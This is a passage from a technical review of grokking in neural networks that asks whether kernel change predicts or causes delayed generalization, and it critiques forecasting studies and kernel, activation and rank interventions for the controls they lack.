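| All weights of a homogeneous network multiplied by c | Multiplied by c | Zero | Constant | No delay involved |
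| Weights turn at constant norm in the small network | Constant | Rises | Rises or falls | No delay involved |
| Polynomial task (Kumar and colleagues) | Rises | Rises | Rises | Delay without weight decay |
| Addition modulo 23 (Kumar and colleagues) | Rises | Unknown | Unknown | Delay without weight decay |
| Ridge regression (Xu and colleagues) | Falls | Zero | Constant | Proportional to 1/(ηλ) |
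| Transformers on addition modulo 97 (Truong and colleagues) | Falls | Unknown | Unknown | Roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) over a limited range |

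## Does kernel change cause or predict delayed generalization?

The kernel distances on images and the last-layer measurements in *Two Speeds of Learning* indicate that the kernel can change before test accuracy rises. But an early change doesn't necessarily predict or cause generalization. A forecast has to give the right onset of generalization in runs that weren't used to design it, while a causal claim needs an experiment in which changing the kernel shifts that onset. One experiment has done this with the NTK and had encouraging results, but it lacked an important control. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used kernel distance or kernel-target alignment to forecast the onset in new runs.

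### Why coming first is not enough

Whether a measure changes before the onset of generalization depends partly on how the change is dated. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tracked the effective dimension of hidden activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. In feed-forward networks learning addition modulo 97, the effective dimension of the deepest layer fell to half its initial value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking came after 250,000 to 500,000. If the change is dated by the sharpest fall instead, it came close to generalization in the run that Kazanskii plotted.

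A measure can also change before generalization in every run without predicting when generalization will occur. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) studied 29 one-layer transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. All of them memorized their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of generalization, defined as 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. A measure that always changed at step 2,000 would come before all 29 onsets without distinguishing early ones from late ones. It is therefore important to check whether the measure changes later in runs that generalize later.

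Runs that never grok are another essential check on any predictor. Mehendale and Chopra also measured how close the weights came to single-frequency waves. In the transformers, this measure rose before the onset in nearly every run that grokked, but it also rose in all seven runs that memorized their training data and never generalized within 25,000 steps. It would therefore have given a false alarm in each of those seven runs. Kernel measures that detect waves could have the same problem. Pracher and colleagues plot the label kernel for only a single run, which isn't enough to rule this out.

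Runs that never grok should otherwise match the runs that do as closely as possible. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares grokking runs with controls that have no weight decay, so a signal that separates the groups might reflect the difference in weight decay rather than upcoming generalization. Six of the seven failed transformers in Mehendale and Chopra's study also had weaker weight decay than the successful ones. The seventh is a better control because it differed only in its random seed.

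### What a forecast has to show

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes strict rules for such forecasts. The forecaster sees only the training log so far and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event that still raise an alarm. Researchers choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% or less, then apply it unchanged to another set.

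Howe requires at least five runs without the event in each set, but five are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if none of the five produces a false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 52%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 such runs with no false alarms.

A good forecast also has to beat simple alternatives. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings and forecast when each would learn to copy repeated sequences. An internal precursor and a threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the loss threshold gave only 50 because it detected the event as it began. All 30 events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,500 for every run would have been wrong by at most about 15%, and a forecast with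 a 15% error would have been no better.

The most important simple alternative to kernel measures for predicting grokking is test loss, which can start to fall before test accuracy rises. Test loss and kernel-target alignment on test examples both use the test labels. If alignment gave no earlier or more reliable warning than test loss, there would be little reason to compute it for forecasting.

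Howe also applied these rules to 466 grokking runs. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. It failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with an altered weight norm. In modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. A spectral measure that required no labels seemed to give a warning of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms in fresh runs. Howe concluded that it had largely detected the experimental intervention rather than the approach of generalization.

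### Existing forecasts of grokking

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, show why accuracy, lead time and false alarms should be considered together. They recorded the probabilities a transformer gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples, and fitted a linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short period. A large error in this model suggests that training has entered an unusual phase. Across 17 new runs, the grokking run had the larger error in about 93% of pairs of one grokking and one non-grokking run.

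The alarms were much less useful. At the chosen threshold, they caught four of the five grokking runs but also went off in six of the 12 others, so most alarms were false. The median lead time was 1,068 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 142 to 2,426. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to three but caught only two grokking runs. On another set of runs, the original rule caught no grokking runs.

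The forecast that comes closest to using a kernel measure is in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It uses the spectral entropy of the covariance matrix of the activations that enter the last layer, which is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 when only one is nonzero. Up to a constant factor, this matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the centered last-layer NTK on the same examples. Spectral entropy therefore depends on the relative sizes of that kernel's eigenvalues, but it doesn't compare the kernel with its initial state or with the labels.

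Across ten transformers learning addition modulo 97, they fitted the formula

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 (H − 0.609)^1.65,

where H is the current spectral entropy. A value of 0.70 thus implies about 4,700 more steps to 99% test accuracy. When they compared predictors, a formula of this kind explained about half the variation in the remaining time, while the weight norm explained 7%. They also tested it on each run after fitting it to the other nine. This is a genuine out-of-sample test, but the headline error of 3.2% is for forecasts made one step before the onset, when answering "now" would be almost exactly right. For forecasts in general, the 95% prediction interval is about 6,000 steps either way, and the average onset is at step 14,360.

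The comparison with other predictors omits both test loss and the number of steps already taken. Omitting the step count matters because the time left before generalization always shrinks as training proceeds, so any steadily falling quantity will correlate with it to some extent. The entropy also collapsed in a feed-forward network that never grokked, so a low value does not guarantee generalization.

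The threshold of 0.609 is also only an average of the entropy at the onset, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. The paper states that entropy crossed 0.609 before the onset in every run, but if entropy falls steadily, a run with its onset at 0.654 could not have crossed 0.609 by then. The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, based on a drop of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps.

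Other forecasts have some of the safeguards a kernel forecast would need. *ILDR* (2026) used one separate seed to fix the alarm thresholds for a geometric measure before running its experiments, and set a rival alarm based on the weight norm. Truong and colleagues tested their norm formula on 46 new runs. None of these forecasts uses NTK distance or kernel-target alignment.

### Pulling the kernel towards a solution

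Pracher and colleagues changed the NTK directly and found that networks generalized sooner. They first trained a teacher network with three hidden layers on half of the unordered pairs modulo 97 and computed its label kernel. Then they trained 40 matched pairs of shallower student networks, each with one hidden layer. Both students in a pair had the same initial weights and the same training examples. During the first 3,000 updates, one of them had an extra term in its loss,

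0.1 ‖K̄ₛ − K̄ₜ‖,

where K̄ₛ and K̄ₜ are the 97 × 97 label kernels of the student and the teacher. This penalty pulled the student's label kernel towards the teacher's. From update 3,000 to update 30,000, both students trained on the ordinary loss alone.

The untreated students reached 50% test accuracy after 20,200 updates on average, and the treated ones after 13,527.5. Within pairs, the mean speedup was a factor of 1.50 and the median 1.49, so a few exceptional pairs do not explain the effect. The average gap of 6,672.5 updates was more than twice as long as the penalty, and the treated students reached 50% accuracy, on average, more than 10,000 updates after the penalty ended. The early change to the kernel therefore had a lasting effect, in the direction that the theory of residual-driven growth predicts.

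The main difficulty is that the teacher's kernel contains information about the solution. A teacher that has learned addition should have periodic structure in its label kernel, which indicates how the 97 answers are arranged in a cycle, whereas the ordinary training labels treat them as unrelated symbols. The label kernel doesn't reveal the answer to any particular sum, because averaging by label removes the inputs. Mallinar and colleagues found that even a fixed kernel could learn modular addition when the inputs encoded the cyclic order. The treated students might have generalized sooner because the penalty gave them similar information.

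The teacher also learned from data the students did not have. Pracher and colleagues drew the teacher's and students' training sets independently, so about half of each student's test examples were in the teacher's training set. The label kernel passes on only averages over these examples, but the student could not have computed the kernel from its own training data.

A shuffled-kernel control would help identify what produced the speedup. It would put the rows and columns of the teacher's label kernel in the same random order and use the result as the target, which would keep the eigenvalues but destroy the cyclic order. If students trained with this target also sped up, the cyclic order could not explain the effect. Pracher and colleagues report only a comparison with untreated students.

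The penalty might also have affected the weight norm. Pracher and colleagues scaled each gradient to length 1 before averaging, so multiplying all the student's weights by a constant leaves its label kernel unchanged. The penalty's gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector, and a very small step along it barely changes the norm. Larger steps increase the norm, however, and the learning rate was 35. The penalty could also change the norm indirectly by altering the gradient of the ordinary loss. Matching the two students' norms would remove this uncertainty.

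Even with both controls, the experiment would show only that useful structure in the kernel can speed up generalization, not that the kernel's own growth determines when generalization begins in untreated networks. A complementary experiment would keep the label kernel's shape fixed during the plateau and check whether generalization began later. Pracher and colleagues note that the penalty alters several waves at once and may affect other parts of training, so the penalty experiment tests the predicted direction of the effect, not their equations for a single wave.

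### Grouping the hidden activations

Other researchers have intervened on hidden activations instead of the NTK. Changing the activations that enter the last layer changes the last-layer kernel, but the full NTK also depends on the gradients of earlier layers, which these experiments did not control.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) includes the kind of controls that the teacher-kernel experiment lacks. Howe trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. He divided the training examples into groups and added a loss that pulls together the activations of examples in the same group and pushes different groups apart. The correct grouping puts examples with the same a + b together. Two alternatives group them by a − b or at random, with similar group sizes and the same form of loss. For a norm-matched control, Howe recorded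 the weight norm in runs with the correct grouping and imposed it on networks trained without grouping.

The table gives the number of runs that reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. The last column compares each run with a baseline run from the same seed, so values below 1 mean faster grokking.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Median onset (epochs) | Median relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
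| Baseline | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 1 |
| Correct grouping, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 1.17 |
| Correct grouping, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 1.22 |
| Correct grouping, strength 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 0.80 |
| Grouping by a − b | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 1.25 |
| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 | at least 2.2 |
| Norm-matched, no grouping | 0 of 15 | over 50,000 | at least 2.2 |

The difference between the correct and random groupings is strong evidence that the content of the imposed structure matters. The evidence that the correct grouping speeds up grokking is much weaker. The fastest run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for its baseline. But eight of the 30 runs with the correct grouping did not grok in time, while every baseline run did. At the highest strength, the median relative time suggests a speedup, but the median onset was later than the baseline's.

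A random grouping is also harmful in itself, because a network can satisfy it only by memorizing. At the highest strength, it delayed fitting the training set until about epoch 10,000 to 15,000. The grouping by a − b is a fairer control because the network can learn it from the same waves in a and b that it needs for addition. These networks grokked almost as reliably as the baseline, but usually later. In a follow-up experiment, Howe grouped numbers by size, which is also a coherent rule but doesn't suit periodic features. Only one of 15 runs generalized.

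The higher weight norm can't explain the successes. The correct grouping raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, but in the norm-matched control, imposing that increase without the grouping prevented grokking in all 15 runs. When Howe kept the correct grouping but held the norm at 45, all ten networks grokked, with a median speedup of 8.6. That speedup can't be attributed to the grouping alone, because every method in that comparison kept the grouping and a lower norm can speed up grokking on its own.

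These results make a shuffled-kernel control more important for Pracher and colleagues' experiment. A wrong target could have no effect on generalization or severely delay it. If it causes a delay, comparing only the correct and shuffled targets would exaggerate the benefit of the correct one, so the comparison would still have to include the untreated students.

### Compressing the hidden activations

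Kazanskii's intervention used no information about the correct answers. It penalized activations for varying in too many directions. If μ₁, μ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, from largest to smallest, the penalty for a target dimension d is

μ_(d+1) + μ_(d+2) + ….

The penalty started at step 2,000 in feed-forward networks and step 1,000 in transformers, and gradually increased to full strength. Kazanskii defined grokking as perfect training accuracy and nearly equal test accuracy for ten consecutive evaluations. Most results are averages over five seeds, but the comparison of target dimensions used ten seeds per setting.

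| Task | Feed-forward network | Speedup | Transformer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 362,100 to 6,900 steps | 52 | 66,400 to 33,000 steps | 2.0 |
| Division | 330,900 to 8,400 steps | 39 | 89,400 to 48,700 steps | 1.8 |
| Permutations | 300,200 to 12,800 steps | 23 | 72,600 to 48,900 steps | 1.5 |

These effects are large, but they come from the best settings in a search and are measured against networks that had no penalty. The penalty also does more than reduce the number of directions, because a network can lower it by making the activations of all examples more alike. A control that reduced the activations' total variation without favoring a few directions would test whether the lower dimension itself is responsible.

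The results for different target dimensions also don't suggest a simple causal link. In feed-forward networks with 128 hidden units, a target of 64 gave the fastest average grokking on addition, while targets of 8 or less made it slower and less consistent. Kazanskii found that the effective dimension fell before grokking in networks trained with the penalty too, but the penalty produced that fall, so the order of events isn't independent evidence of cause.

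In their study of spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. They kept the activations spread out during training by mixing 10% of another example's activations into those of each example. This moved the average onset from step 14,360 to 19,420, or to 22,664 when they also matched the weight norms to those of ordinary runs, so the change in norm does not explain the delay. But the mixing also gives the last layer information from an example that usually has a different answer. This makes the training task harder, which could cause the delay regardless of the entropy.

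### Rank falls too late to be the trigger

A change can closely accompany grokking without triggering it, as with the rank of the weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss dropped suddenly as the weights became low-rank, and suggests that weight decay promotes generalization by lowering the rank. Mehendale and Chopra examined the timing more closely, then tested the effect of imposing low rank.

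They found that the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in use) of the weights entering the transformers' feed-forward block fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, in both early and late runs. The correlation between the time of the onset and the time of the fastest fall was 0.99. From step 4,000 to the end of training, this rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in those that didn't.

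The fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, but onset meant reaching 95% test accuracy. Test accuracy already averaged 34% when the fall began, and in 28 of the 29 runs it had first passed 10% before then. The compression was therefore part of the transition, but it came too late to start the rise in accuracy.

The experiments limited the rank by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, whose inner dimension sets the highest possible rank. This change alters training even without a rank limit, so the proper control is a product that allows full rank. The table shows results for five seeds per setting, and the average onsets include only the runs that grokked.

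| Highest rank | Feed-forward input weights: grokked | Average onset | Embedding: grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The final networks needed only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input weights and eight in the embedding, so most of these limits were high enough to allow the solution. Limiting rank still did not reliably speed up grokking. The few lower averages come from settings in which some runs failed, and leaving out the failures makes an average look better. The embedding results are also noisy, since a limit of 24 worked more often than a limit of 32.

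In a separate feed-forward network, replacing W with an unrestricted product moved the average onset from step 12,483 to step 1,667. With the product's rank limited to 64, the onset was at step 2,450. That is about five times earlier than in the original network, but 47% later than with the unrestricted product, which is the proper control. Limiting the rank therefore delayed the onset.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. This may be consistent with Kazanskii's speedups, because Kazanskii compressed activations after an initial period of training, while the rank limits applied to weights from the first step. Timing also mattered within Kazanskii's experiments, where starting the penalty at step 500 or 1,000 worked much less well than starting it between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

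Low rank also doesn't ensure that the remaining directions suit the task. In the four-point example, the kernels yyᵀ and zzᵀ both have rank 1, but only yyᵀ matches the labels. So the failure of the rank limits is weak evidence about whether kernel alignment can cause generalization.
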